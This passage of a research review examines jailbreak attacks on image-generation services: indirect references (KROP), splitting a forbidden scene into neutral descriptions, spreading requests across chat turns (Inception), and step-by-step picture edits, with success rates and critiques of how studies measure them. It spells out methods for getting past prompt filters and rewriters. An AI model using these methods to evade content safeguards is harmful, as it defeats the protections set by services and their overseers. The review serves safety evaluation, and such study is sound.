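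KROP uses the language model's knowledge in place of the existing software, and references to well-known facts in place of the gadgets. Martin and Yeung give the harmless example of a filter that blocks the words "Hello" and "World". An attacker could split the words into fragments and ask the model to join them, but filters often catch this. The attacker can instead ask for the first thing that everyone prints when learning to code. The model supplies "Hello, World!" because the phrase appears in many of the programming lessons it was trained on, and the question passes the filter because it contains neither blocked word. The analogy with software is loose, because a machine instruction has the same effect every time, while a language model may misinterpret a reference or answer it differently the next time.

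Suppose an image service forbids elephants, and a user asks for the animals that Hannibal took across the Alps. The rewriter can identify the animals, so it may write "elephants" in the revised prompt or describe large gray animals with trunks and tusks. A word list applied before the rewriter misses the request, while one applied afterwards catches "elephants" but not the description. To stop the description, the service needs a filter that compares meanings or one that examines the picture.

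After ChatGPT refused a direct request for a picture of a famous cartoon character smoking, Martin and Yeung used indirect references to get one from DALL·E 3. They don't say how many attempts it took or how often the same request worked again, so the method could work nearly every time or only one time in 50. They also disguised both the character and the action, so the example doesn't show whether both disguises were necessary.

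Another demonstration in the paper uses a database instead of an image generator. It is easier to interpret because Martin and Yeung wrote the rule themselves and so knew exactly which instruction the model had failed to follow. They told a language model never to use the command that deletes a table. It refused when they asked for the command directly, but produced it when they referred to a well-known webcomic that contains it. This is again only one success, and the paper gives no success rate.

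Another problem is that the DALL·E 3 demonstration dates from 2024, and its method may have stopped working well before OpenAI retired the service. *RISE* (2026) re-ran two older attacks that disguise the wording of a request in other ways. One succeeded 96% of the time on the open image model SDXL, and the other 92% of the time on a version of Stable Diffusion with added safety measures, but both scored 0% on DALL·E 3. The researchers had to replace the language models used in the original attacks because those models now refused to help, but the high scores on the open models suggest that the replacements worked.

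### How often indirect references work

Larger tests show that describing something without naming it often works, but most don't show that the rewriter is responsible. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) used 60-word descriptions to get pictures of copyrighted characters from DALL·E 3, which blocked requests that named the characters. They include examples of the pictures.

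Hoag, Modas and colleagues at Sony (2026) tested 11 hosted models and three open ones in March 2026 for *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. They used 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, characters and company logos. Some prompts gave the name, and others described the subject in keywords or in 30 or 60 words. On average, the models refused 7–8% of the descriptions and produced recognizable protected content for 27–28%. They produced such content for about 50% of the prompts with names, because many services rarely blocked names.

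Descriptions made the most difference on services that blocked names. Runway's Gen-4 Image refused nearly every prompt that named a comic-book superhero or villain. When Hoag and colleagues used 60-word descriptions of the same characters, 43% of the descriptions produced recognizable content.

The vision-language model that judged the pictures was right 67.7% of the time on a separate set of labeled pictures, and it tended to flag protected content where there was none. It also counted any character, celebrity or logo it recognized, even if the prompt had described a different one. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between 43% and almost nothing is too large for these errors to explain easily.

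Hoag and colleagues ran the open models locally, without a hosted service's rewriter, so those results are the best evidence on the rewriter's role. FLUX.1-dev produced recognizable content for 59% of the 60-word descriptions of superheroes and villains, compared with 39% for DALL·E 3. An image model can evidently produce a famous character from a description of its appearance, so these attacks don't need a rewriter. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) gives a similar explanation for an attack in which the attacker's own language models write metaphors. The metaphors are ambiguous enough to pass the safety checks, and the image model sometimes interprets them in the forbidden sense.

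KROP relies on facts more than on appearance. "A large gray animal with a trunk" describes what an elephant looks like, while interpreting "the animal Hannibal took across the Alps" requires some knowledge of history. Tests with harmless prompts show that image models are weaker at this second kind of reference. *WISE* (2025), a benchmark of prompts that require outside knowledge, used GPT-4o to turn indirect requests into direct ones. For example, a request for a common Mother's Day plant became "Carnation". Nearly all the image models scored substantially better on the rewritten prompts, and the weaker ones tended to gain most.

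*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a paper by the developers of an open image model, reports that rewriting helped more when the rewriter had more world knowledge and reasoned better. Neither study tested forbidden content. But a rewriter that can work out "carnation" from a clue can probably work out a forbidden subject in the same way, unless its safety training stops it. Better rewriters should solve harder clues.

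In *PC²*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on a current type of service. In November 2025 they tried to get ChatGPT to draw real public figures in politically sensitive scenes. All 240 direct requests failed. They then replaced the names of people and objects with indirect descriptions and also used a technique that exploits the filters' uneven coverage of languages. The success rate rose to 86% with GPT-4o as the conversational model, 68% with GPT-5 and 76% with GPT-5.1. Human annotators counted an attempt as a success only if the picture showed both the intended person and the intended scene.

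Most of that success depended on the language technique. When Choi and colleagues reversed it by translating the prompts into the languages most relevant to their subjects, 14–18% still succeeded, which they attribute to the indirect descriptions. They also tested SurrogatePrompt, an older method that replaces people and objects with their typical characteristics. It succeeded on GPT-4o for about 8% of the 121 prompts that involved an object or gesture. Indirect description alone seems to have worked roughly one time in ten, though an attacker who tuned the descriptions for a single language might do better.

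Choi and colleagues also found a reason the rate isn't higher. In one example, a vague description passed the filters but produced an anonymous person. A more detailed description in English identified the intended person, but the service blocked it. The clues that let a rewriter recognize a subject can also let a filter recognize it, particularly if the filter is a capable language model.

ChatGPT sometimes responded to these prompts by offering several interpretations or options. Unless it cited a policy violation, the researchers told it to go ahead with one of them, so the success rates include some attempts that took two messages. These replies are the most direct sign in any of these studies that the service's language model, and not only its image model, was interpreting the indirect descriptions.

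## Splitting a forbidden scene into harmless descriptions

While an indirect reference hides one subject behind a clue, an attacker who wants a whole scene can name every object in it openly and leave out only the word for the scene. In *Divide-and-Conquer Attack*, Deng and Chen (2023) automated this approach with a language model. They posted the first version in December 2023 and the latest in November 2024.

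Suppose a service forbids birthday parties. The attacker's language model works out what people, clothes, actions, objects and background a picture of one would contain. It describes each in neutral words, then joins the descriptions into a single passage. The passage never mentions a birthday or a party, but it might describe a round cake on a table, eight lit candles on the cake, balloons tied to the chairs, and children in paper hats watching a girl who leans forward with her cheeks puffed out.

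A word list doesn't block this description, because cakes, candles and balloons all have other uses. A filter that compares meanings is more likely to catch it, because the whole passage may still be close in meaning to "birthday party". But details about the icing and the wallpaper can move the passage away from the forbidden phrase without changing what the picture shows. Deng and Chen see the root cause as the fact that many different texts lead to much the same picture, and a filter recognizes only some of them.

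The method suits scenes whose meaning comes from how the parts relate. If the service forbade balloons, dividing the scene would not help, because one part would still be a balloon. The attacker would have to describe the balloon indirectly, as in the attacks on named characters. This fits Deng and Chen's results, in which the pictures matched the original requests better for violence, crime and discrimination than for blood and eroticism, where the service often objects to a single visible element. Deng and Chen suggest that a finer breakdown might close the gap, but they didn't test one.

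### The test on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney

Deng and Chen assembled VBCDE, a set of 100 prompts that ask for forbidden content. It is named after its five categories: violence, bloodiness, crime, discrimination and eroticism. They released it separately as *VBCDE-100* (2024), and other researchers have since used it to test their own attacks.

The attack used six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and the much smaller Qwen-14B, to turn the 100 prompts into 3,600 disguised ones. This step did not involve contacting an image generator, so unlike attacks that find their wording by trial and error, it produced no failed attempts that a service could notice.

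The researchers then sent newly written prompts to DALL·E 3 and Midjourney V6 (single use), and later resent some of the successful ones (re-use). The figures are the best reported for each service.

| | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney V6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate, single use | 76.7% | 64% |
| Bypass rate, re-use | 98% | 84% |

The attack was cheap. Deng and Chen put the average cost of a disguised prompt at 3.5 cents with GPT-4, or about 28 prompts for a dollar. With Qwen-14B, a dollar bought up to 83. These figures cover the attacker's language model but not the cost of generating the images.

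The averages hide differences between the categories. Deng and Chen describe erotic prompts as strictly restricted, with a much lower bypass rate on single use than on re-use. If prompts in four categories passed 90% of the time and those in the fifth only 20%, the average would still be 76%.

### What the bypass rates measure

All four figures are bypass rates, and DALL·E 3 softened many prompts before drawing them, so some of the returned pictures may have been harmless.

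Deng and Chen also checked the content by comparing each picture with the original forbidden prompt using CLIP similarity. For reference, they measured 100 harmless prompts against their own pictures, which scored 0.274 on average. Pictures from re-used prompts scored close to or above that average, while pictures from single use scored lower. This is some evidence that the re-used prompts produced the intended scenes, although a picture can score well without the decisive element.

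The re-use figures also depend on selection, because the researchers re-sent prompts that had already passed and whose pictures matched the original request well. Suppose half of an attacker's prompts always pass and the other half never do. The bypass rate on single use is 50%. If the attacker re-sends only the prompts that passed, the re-use rate is 100%, even though the attack hasn't improved. Choosing prompts whose pictures matched well also favors the similarity scores.

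In *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the divide-and-conquer attack on the open image model Stable Diffusion 1.4, protected by a text classifier and the model's built-in safety checker. On one prompt set, only 3.6% of new prompts succeeded, but 90.3% of the prompts that had succeeded once succeeded again when reused. A fixed text filter gives the same result every time for the same prompt, so a prompt that passes it once will keep passing, and only the picture varies.

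Deng and Chen's re-use rate is still useful because it shows that a prompt that worked once usually worked again. They sent 180 prompts to DALL·E 3 ten times each. Every prompt passed at least six times, and half passed every time. An attacker could save a working prompt or share it. But the 98% figure doesn't measure the chance that a newly disguised request will pass.

The Midjourney figures are much less certain because they come from 25 prompts for single use and five for re-use. If each of the 25 counts once, 64% means 16 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 80%. The re-use figure covers 200 pictures, but these came from sending each of the five prompts ten times, with four pictures returned each time. Five other prompts might have given a very different rate.

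### Later tests of the same attack

Other researchers have since re-run the attack, usually to compare it with a new attack of their own. They had little reason to tune it carefully, so their results may understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Wen and colleagues tested it on DALL·E 3. So did *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* and *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested it on GPT-image-2, a newer OpenAI model.

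| Study | Image generator | Bypass rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and Chen | DALL·E 3 | up to 76.7% | not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | 93.3% | 6.7% or 26.7% |
| *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks* | DALL·E 3 | 65% | 40–50% |
| Wen and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | not reported | about 15% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-image-2 | 93.3% | 0% or 2.2% |

The two success rates given for Liu and colleagues, and for Li and colleagues, come from two automatic detectors that checked the same pictures, one per prompt. In the 2025 test, 28 of 30 prompts produced a picture. One detector found forbidden content in eight of the pictures and the other in two, a fourfold difference in the success rate.

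Liu and colleagues also tested 30 undisguised, human-written prompts in the same categories. DALL·E 3 returned pictures for only 20 of them, but one detector found forbidden content in ten of those pictures and the other in three. The divide-and-conquer attack therefore got more pictures through, but no more forbidden ones. The two groups used different prompts, and a gap of one or two pictures could be chance, but the comparison provides no evidence that the disguise helped with a single picture per prompt.

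The gap is widest on GPT-image-2. Li and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a sample of 45 prompts, of which 42 produced a picture and at most one succeeded on the first picture. With four pictures per prompt, the success rate rose to 2.2% or 13.3%, depending on the detector.

This may have happened because the service softened the prompts, or because the attacker's own model removed so much that the forbidden scene was gone before the service received the text. Li and colleagues favor the second explanation, and their tests on open models support it. They put ShieldGemma, a language model that works as a safety filter, in front of Stable Diffusion 3.5, with no rewriter in between that could have softened the prompts. The attack still got 59.3% of its prompts past the filter, but only 10.7% or 12.0% succeeded with one picture.

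In the same experiments, ShieldGemma let through 59.3% of the divide-and-conquer prompts, while a simpler text classifier let through 34%. The classifier was the weaker filter against Li and colleagues' own attack, letting through 75.3% of prompts compared with ShieldGemma's 49.3%. Li and colleagues say that ShieldGemma judges the intent of a whole sentence. A passage about cakes and balloons shows no intent to break a rule, which may be why ShieldGemma blocked fewer of the divide-and-conquer prompts than the classifier did.

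Deng and Chen expected the attack to become more dangerous as language models improved. The GPT-image-2 result doesn't support this, even though Li and colleagues used a much newer model, GPT-5.4, for the attack. Better models may write more natural descriptions, but they have also had more safety training. This training may lead a model to tone down a violent scene even when it doesn't refuse to describe it, much as a service's rewriter would.

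The highest success rate in the table, 40–50%, comes from a test with only ten prompts per category. *RISE* warns against directly comparing published DALL·E 3 results, because papers differ in the version they attacked, the number of attempts, the kinds of content, the judge and what they count as one case. All of these differences could affect comparisons between the rates in the table.

### A simulated system and filtered Stable Diffusion

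Two further comparisons found much lower success rates than Deng and Chen did. In *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated image service to test Inception, their attack that spreads a request over several chat turns. As a baseline, they ran the divide-and-conquer attack in a single prompt. It succeeded on 9.7% of the VBCDE prompts and 16.7% of another set, UnsafeDiff. On re-use, the rates were 8.3% and 12.7%.

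The first of these results, 9.7%, and the original study's 76.7% measure different things, although both come from the same 100 starting prompts. Deng and Chen counted an attempt as a success if the system returned a picture. In the simulated system, an attempt succeeded only if OpenAI's text moderator accepted the prompt, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew it, OpenAI's image moderator accepted the picture, and GPT-4o then judged the picture unsafe. The image moderator would probably reject a very explicit picture, and a mild one wouldn't count as unsafe, so only pictures between the two could succeed.

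The simulated system also had no rewriter for single prompts, as far as Zhao and colleagues describe it. If DALL·E 3's rewriter had helped the original attack, its absence would lower the success rate. But we can't tell from this experiment whether the rewriter helped, because the image model, the filters and the attacker's prompts changed at the same time. Other single-prompt attacks also did badly in this system, succeeding between 2% and about 12% of the time. Divide-and-conquer was the best of them on UnsafeDiff, so its low score reflects a strict system at least as much as a weak attack.

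Wen and colleagues published the other comparison in September 2026. They ran the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4, kept its built-in checker on, and added one of five other filters at a time. On single use, the success rate ranged from 3.6% with a text classifier to 44.4% with an image classifier. Results also varied widely between prompt sets behind the same filter. With the text classifier, 3.6% of one set succeeded and 34.1% of another.

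These figures aren't directly comparable with Deng and Chen's either. They count successful pictures, and they come from different prompts and an older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, with no rewriter. That model may also have missed part of the text, because its CLIP text encoder accepts only 77 tokens (words or word fragments). The encoder cuts off the end of a longer passage unless someone shortens it first, so if the balloons and candles come last, the image model never receives them. DALL·E 3 was built for long descriptions, which suits an attack that makes prompts longer.

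The paper by Wen and colleagues also contains errors in two results of their own attack, where the text and the table differ by exactly ten percentage points, so the broad range is more reliable than any single figure in it.

*Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks* tested the divide-and-conquer attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with eight kinds of filter, and the bypass rate ranged from 21% to 100% depending on the filter. Surprisingly, the lowest rate was against a plain list of banned words, which the attack should have been able to avoid. The attacker's model may have left some banned words in the prompt. A longer prompt is also more likely to contain a listed word, even if the word is harmless in context.

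The attack helps little when the forbidden content is text inside the picture, because that text needs its exact words and can't be replaced with piece-by-piece descriptions as a scene can. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested this on seven recent image models, including GPT Image 1.5 and two from Google. Across two sets of requests, divide-and-conquer scored between 0 and 10 percentage points higher than asking directly.

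### Which component joins the parts

The attack works only if the separate descriptions recombine into the forbidden scene. In Deng and Chen's study, the attacker's own language model did part of the recombining. In its last step, it joined the descriptions into one passage, so the text that the service received already had the children standing around the cake and the girl leaning towards the candles.

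The service's rewriter may have done more of the reassembly. A language model can easily infer a birthday from candles on a cake, balloons and paper hats, and it is instructed to produce a coherent scene. It might add wrapped presents or write "birthday party" in the revised prompt. Either would help the image model, though a filter placed after the rewriter could catch the forbidden phrase. The rewriter might equally recognize the scene and refuse, or replace the candles with a lamp.

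In the first version of their paper, Deng and Chen reported that GPT-4 helped the attack by making sense of fragmented prompts and turning them into pictures, but also hindered it by helping to recognize sensitive prompts. They didn't measure the two effects separately, so a high bypass rate on DALL·E 3 doesn't show whether the rewriter helped the attack, hindered it, or passed the text on almost unchanged.

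The image model draws all the parts in one picture, so the cake, the candles and the children end up in the same room. A viewer recognizes a birthday party, even if no component of the service represented the scene as one.

In one example, Deng and Chen sent a disguised prompt to DALL·E 3 sentence by sentence and compared each new picture with the original request. The pictures became more similar to the request as they added sentences. This fits their explanation, but each request in a chat passes through both the language model and the image model, so the example can't separate their effects. The result also depends on the chat retaining the earlier sentences.

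Image models can often produce the forbidden scene from divide-and-conquer prompts without a service's rewriter. In *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks*, 68–81% of these prompts succeeded, depending on the filter and the judge, when Stable Diffusion 1.4 had only a filter on the finished picture. The attacker's model had written the prompts, though, so this doesn't show how well an image model would join parts that arrived as a loose list.

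Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, studied recombination without any disguise. They collected 51 pairs of things that are acceptable separately but suggest something forbidden together, and wrote roughly 20,000 test prompts. One of the milder pairs, a child and an arcade, can suggest underage gambling. They tested 13 image models, and they attribute the ability to compose a scene mainly to the image model itself rather than to the rest of the service, which may include a rewriter and filters.

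Their results for the open model FLUX.1 show how reliably this can happen. It drew both things in 99.35% of the pictures. Of those pictures, only 0.93% avoided the forbidden meaning. The share of all pictures that showed both things and carried the forbidden meaning was therefore

0.9935 × (1 − 0.0093) ≈ 0.984

or about 98.4%. Models that followed instructions less well looked safer, partly because they often failed to draw one of the two things. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better image models are more exposed to this problem, since they draw what the prompt describes.

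The 98.4% figure needs some caution. The researchers told the prompt-writing language model to make the two things interact in a way that suggested the forbidden meaning, so the prompts already described much of the composition. Whether a child in an arcade suggests gambling is also partly a matter of interpretation, and the figure depends on an automatic judge trained for this purpose. But the study is good evidence that a capable image model can combine two objects convincingly without a rewriter.

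Researchers could test directly what the rewriter adds by using FLUX.2, which lets users turn its rewriter on or off. Harmless scenes would work best because filters wouldn't remove any of the pictures. Researchers could write 100 descriptions of birthday parties without using the phrase "birthday party", generate several pictures from each with the rewriter on and several with it off, and ask judges who don't know which setting was used whether each picture shows a birthday party.

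The test should include each description in two forms, as a finished passage and as an unordered list of parts. If the rewriter joins the parts into a scene, turning it off should make little difference to the passages and a large difference to the lists. If the image model joins them, both forms should work about equally well with the rewriter on or off. The researchers would also need a third group of prompts that ask for a birthday party directly, to show how often the image model draws a recognizable one.

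They should save every revised prompt and count how many name the party, which would show how often a filter placed after the rewriter could have caught the scene from a single phrase. They could then repeat the test with the rewriter instructed to avoid birthday parties, to see how often it recognizes the scene from its parts and how often it only removes the name.

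## Spreading a request over several chat turns

The divide-and-conquer attack puts every part of a scene into one prompt, so a prompt filter can still consider the parts together. In a chat, an attacker can send the parts one at a time. The filter then checks each message separately, and the service combines the parts afterwards because users expect a chat to remember their earlier requests.

Someone who asks for a dog on a beach and then types "make it a puppy" wants a puppy on a beach. In a service such as ChatGPT with DALL·E 3, the image model drew each picture from a single text, so the service had to use its chat memory to build a new revised prompt from the whole conversation.

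### Three kinds of chat memory

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of chat memory, all of which come with LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building applications on language models.

The simplest kind of rewriting stage joins all the user's messages into one prompt. A chat about a dog might produce "a dog on a beach, a red scarf, sunset". This keeps every detail but handles corrections poorly. If a user asks for "a dog on a beach" and then writes "make it a puppy", the image model receives both phrases and has to interpret what "it" refers to.

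The second kind uses a language model to summarize the conversation. It can turn the same two messages into "a puppy on a beach", though it may drop a detail that seems unimportant. Zhao and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation of DALL·E 3, report that ChatGPT built its final prompts this way.

The third kind stores each message as a vector and retrieves the ones closest in meaning to the current request. Zhao and colleagues' version retrieved five. That suits long conversations in which most messages no longer matter, but if a user has described a scene in eight messages, retrieving five leaves out three of them.

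Zhao and colleagues compared the three kinds of memory by cutting prompts into pieces, passing the pieces through each one, and scoring how close the result was in meaning to the original. They used the forbidden prompts in VBCDE and UnsafeDiff, with no filters running. A score of 1 means the two texts match.

| Chat memory | VBCDE | UnsafeDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | 0.857 | 0.880 |
| Summarizing | 0.817 | 0.755 |
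| Retrieving | 0.650 | 0.801 |

Joining kept the most meaning on both sets. Whether the other methods kept enough depends on the threshold. In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues took a score of 0.85 to indicate the same meaning, and only joining reached it. In the final version they lowered the threshold to 0.8, which summarizing passed on one set and retrieving on the other. They summarized with BART, a language model from 2019, and a current chat model would probably lose less meaning.

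### Why a filter on each message misses the request

Zhao and colleagues' simulated service checks each message as it arrives and stores the accepted ones. If the user's messages are q₁ to qₙ, the picture comes from

picture = image model(memory(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ))

The input filter checks each chat turn separately. It never checks the combined memory of those turns, which is the only text that contains the whole request. The request as a whole is therefore not checked until the output filter runs, after the image model has drawn the picture.

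Some real services use a different order. Microsoft listed its content filter after the rewriter, and Villa and colleagues inferred the same for DALL·E 3. A filter in that position would check the combined text. The simulated service has no check at that point, which the attack exploits, so it may be easier to attack in this respect than DALL·E 3 was.

A simple calculation shows why small pieces can pass. Suppose a filter gives each text a harm score h between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above a threshold t. If an attacker could divide a request into n parts that shared the harm equally, each part would score h/n, and all of them would pass once

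h/n ≤ t, or n ≥ h/t

In a hypothetical example, a filter blocks any prompt that scores above 0.3, so it blocks a request that scores 0.9. If the request were split into three equal parts, each would score 0.3, exactly at the threshold. With four parts, each would score 0.225 and pass. Lowering the threshold would only force the attacker to use more parts.

Real requests don't divide this evenly, because a single part can account for the whole harm score. Suppose a service forbids umbrellas, and a user requests an old woman feeding pigeons and holding a red umbrella. The woman, her age and the pigeons all score zero, but the umbrella still scores 0.9. Splitting the request into smaller pieces doesn't help, since one of them will always contain the umbrella.

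A forbidden birthday party is easier to split across turns, because the cake and the candles may each score close to zero even though the complete scene scores 0.9. As in the divide-and-conquer attack, splitting is hard when the harm lies in a single part.

### How Inception divides a request

Zhao and colleagues' attack, Inception, has a separate step for the hard case. It first uses standard grammar software to split a sentence into a main statement and its descriptive phrases. The request about the pigeons would become "woman feeding pigeons", "old woman" and "red umbrella", which the attacker would send as separate messages.

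Any piece the service accepts stays in the chat memory. If the service blocks a piece, the attacker's own language model rewords it more neutrally, and a similarity check rejects rewordings that differ too much from the original. The attack then splits the new wording and tries again. For example, it might reword the umbrella as a cloth canopy on a stick, then ask for the canopy in one message and the stick in the next.

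The service then has to recombine the pieces, which can fail. An image model asked for a woman, some pigeons, a canopy and a stick might draw an umbrella, or it might draw a market stall and a walking cane. A language model that summarizes the chat might recognize the umbrella and write "umbrella", or it might just as easily leave out the stick.

Zhao and colleagues call the sequence of messages a "pseudo-gradient". A gradient shows which way to change something to get closer to a goal, and an outside attacker can't compute one without access to the model. Here, each accepted message is meant to bring the remembered text one step closer to the target. The derivation assumes that the memory ends up with the full meaning of the original request. This is only roughly true, since the measured similarities were between 0.650 and 0.880.

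In the first version of *Inception* (2025), Zhao and colleagues tested spreading the request over turns and rewording it, each without the other, to see how much each contributed to the attack's success. The results are attack success rates for single use.

| | VBCDE | UnsafeDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 45% | 40% |
| Rewording without splitting | 42% | 26% |
| Splitting without rewording | 39% | 26% |

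Splitting the request over several turns added about three successes on VBCDE's 100 prompts, which could easily be chance. It added seven on UnsafeDiff's 50 prompts, which is better evidence that splitting helps. On VBCDE, though, a reworded single prompt did nearly as well as a whole conversation.

### Results in the simulated service

Zhao and colleagues presented the final version at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. It uses stricter filters (OpenAI's moderation tools for text and pictures), and the success rates are lower.

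| Prompt set | Inception | Best rival attack |
|---|---|---|
| VBCDE | 32.3% | 12.3% |
| UnsafeDiff | 28.7% | 16.7% |

The choice of image model made little difference to Inception's success rate, which stayed between 31.7% and 34.3% on VBCDE and between 28.3% and 30.3% on UnsafeDiff across three open models. One of the three was the model from the first version, so the stricter filters probably caused the fall from 45%.

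A larger test used 1,000 prompts from I2P, a public collection of unsafe prompts. Inception succeeded on 26.8% of them and the divide-and-conquer attack on 9.2%. Chain of Attack, which jailbreaks chatbots by spreading a request over several turns, succeeded on 2.4%, although it used more messages than Inception.

That last result shows that using several turns isn't enough. Attacks on chatbots usually surround the request with an innocent setting, such as a chemistry course. A chatbot can separate the question from its setting and answer it. An image model draws from everything in its prompt, so, as Zhao and colleagues explain, the added context ends up in the picture and crowds out what the attacker wanted. Inception, by contrast, adds little to the original sentence.

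Zhao and colleagues checked their automatic judge, GPT-4o, against their own judgments, using only pictures on which all three annotators agreed. GPT-4o flagged 93.7% of the unsafe pictures and none of the safe ones. But the check left out borderline pictures, and an attack that rewords harmful details into neutral ones probably produces many of them.

The attack is also easy to notice. A successful conversation took about 12 messages on VBCDE and 10 on UnsafeDiff, including blocked ones. A company that links requests from the same user would see refusals followed by milder versions of the same phrase. The divide-and-conquer attack leaves no such record while the attacker prepares a prompt.

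### ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok

Surprisingly, the success rates were higher on commercial services than on the laboratory copy, at 48.0% on ChatGPT, 52.3% on Gemini and 56.7% on Grok. The services' filters may have been more lenient than OpenAI's moderation tools, or their language models may have been better at joining the pieces into a coherent scene.

The procedure could also have raised the rates. For the ChatGPT examples in the first version, Zhao and colleagues developed the message sequences on their simulated service and then typed them into ChatGPT by hand. Sequences that already worked on one system are more likely than untested ones to work on the next, as with the re-used prompts in Deng and Chen's study.

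Zhao and colleagues label the image models behind the three services as DALL·E 3, Imagen and Aurora. Those labels are uncertain, because a chat website doesn't let an outsider choose or verify its image model, and a company can replace the model at any time. The paper's reference for Aurora is Grok's website, accessed on 28 July 2025, which suggests the Grok test took place around then. The three rates are best understood as results for chat services in about 2025, and they are weak evidence about any particular image model.

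They also don't show what the services' language models contributed, since nobody could switch those off. For that, the simulated service is more useful.

### What a language model adds to the memory

Joining messages requires no language model, but summarizing them does, so comparing an attack's success rate under the two methods shows whether the language model makes the attack more or less effective.

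In the first version of the paper, Inception succeeded on 40% of the UnsafeDiff prompts when the service joined messages and on 30% when it summarized them. The language model apparently hindered the attack, seemingly because its summaries lost detail. Summaries preserved less meaning on UnsafeDiff than on any other set (0.755, compared with 0.880 for joining). In some of Zhao and colleagues' failed attempts, the summary had lost the harmful meaning.

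These failures have a similar effect to softening but a different cause. A rewriter with safety training softens a prompt because it has learned to avoid harsh content. BART was built to shorten text, and its summary can omit a harmful detail just as it can omit a harmless one, such as a red scarf. An attacker could get around accidental omissions by repeating the important details, but repetition might not work against a model trained to remove them.

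The difference between 40% and 30% is also only five prompts out of 50. The order reversed on re-use, with summarizing more vulnerable. That could be a selection effect, since a sequence that survives summarizing once may be one of the more robust ones. But the re-use result deserves little weight, because the first version of the paper describes re-use as closely following single use.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the better a chat memory captures what the user wants, the easier it is to jailbreak, and their single-use results fit this. If they are right, summaries would offer less protection as language models improve, unless developers also train those models to notice what the pieces request together. The comparison more firmly establishes that Inception can work without a language model in the service. Joining the messages with commas was enough, as long as no filter checked the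 combined list.

### Editing a picture step by step

In *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) first request an acceptable picture and then ask for changes that make it unacceptable. This attack does depend on the service having a component that understands instructions.

Suppose a service refuses to draw a sign that reads "The museum is open". A user asks for a sign that reads "The museum is not open", and then asks the service to delete the word "not". The service allows the first request. The second also contains nothing forbidden, and recognizing that it would produce the refused sign requires knowing what the sign already says.

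Simply joining the two messages would work badly here, because the image model would receive the original sentence together with an instruction to delete part of it. Some component has to make the edit, and in ChatGPT at the time this was probably the language model, which would have written a new revised prompt with the sign's final wording. A filter on the revised prompt could then have read the complete sentence, although the second message didn't contain it.

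Wang and colleagues used three kinds of edit. An attacker can add something harmless and later delete it, as in the museum example. They can also leave something out and insert it later, or replace something and change it back. The edits applied to words, single characters or objects in the picture. About four-fifths of the test cases concerned slogans printed in the picture, and 19.3% involved pictures without any text.

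The researchers began with 150 forbidden requests that all four services refused when asked directly. A language model turned these into 1,070 editing sequences, about seven per request. Human annotators judged the results. The second column comes from a random sample of 50 requests, and a request seems to count as a success if any of its sequences worked.

| Service | Success per sequence | Success per request |
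|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32.5% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.6% | 60% |

Wang and colleagues summarize this as success in over 60% of cases. Counted by request, the success rate was above 60% on three of the services and exactly 60% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Counted by individual sequence, it was above 60% only on GPT-4o, and nearly three in four sequences failed on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

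The two columns together also show that some requests were much harder than others. If every sequence on Gemini 1.5 Pro had an independent 27.6% chance of success, the probability that at least one of seven would succeed would be 1 − 0.724⁷, or about 90%. The actual figure was 60%, so a good share of the requests probably failed however they were divided.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues tried five tricks from attacks on chatbots, such as role play and appeals to pity. None succeeded on more than 14% of the 50 requests. The test was somewhat uneven, because each trick had one fixed wording while the editing attack had several sequences per request. Even so, a single editing sequence did better on average than any of the tricks.

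The 14% is also a weak baseline because these tricks are meant to persuade a chatbot to ignore its rules, without disguising the forbidden request. The paper's appendix reports a 57% success rate for SneakyPrompt, an attack that searches for substitute words by trial and error. That is close to the 62.3% for editing on GPT-4o, though SneakyPrompt took 25 queries on average instead of two. The 57% seems to come from tests on DALL·E 2, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

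Adding something and then deleting it worked best, with an average success rate of 49%, compared with 44% and 45% for the other two kinds of edit. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the other edits have to mention the sensitive word at some point, while this one mentions only a harmless word. That explanation fits the results on Gemini 1.5, where the rate was 43% for this edit and 30% and 34% for the others. On GPT-4o the three rates were almost equal, so its safeguards may not have been checking the edits for sensitive words.

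The success rate of edits to pictured objects varied the most between services. These edits succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-4o and 11% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the success of edits to slogans depended less on the service.

Wang and colleagues also expanded 50 test cases that had failed with two steps to three to five steps by hand. The success rate rose with each added step, which is consistent with the threshold argument, but some of the rise may have come from retrying the failed cases.

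### Whether more turns help on newer models

The evaluations of both attacks compare a carefully built conversation with other attacks, so they don't show how much the turns themselves matter. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, using 781 forbidden scenes. Each scene is written both as a single prompt and as a sequence of four turns, in which the model draws a picture and then edits it three times. The sequences were fixed in advance, so they didn't adapt to refusals.

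| Model | One prompt | Four turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 53.9% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 60.2% |
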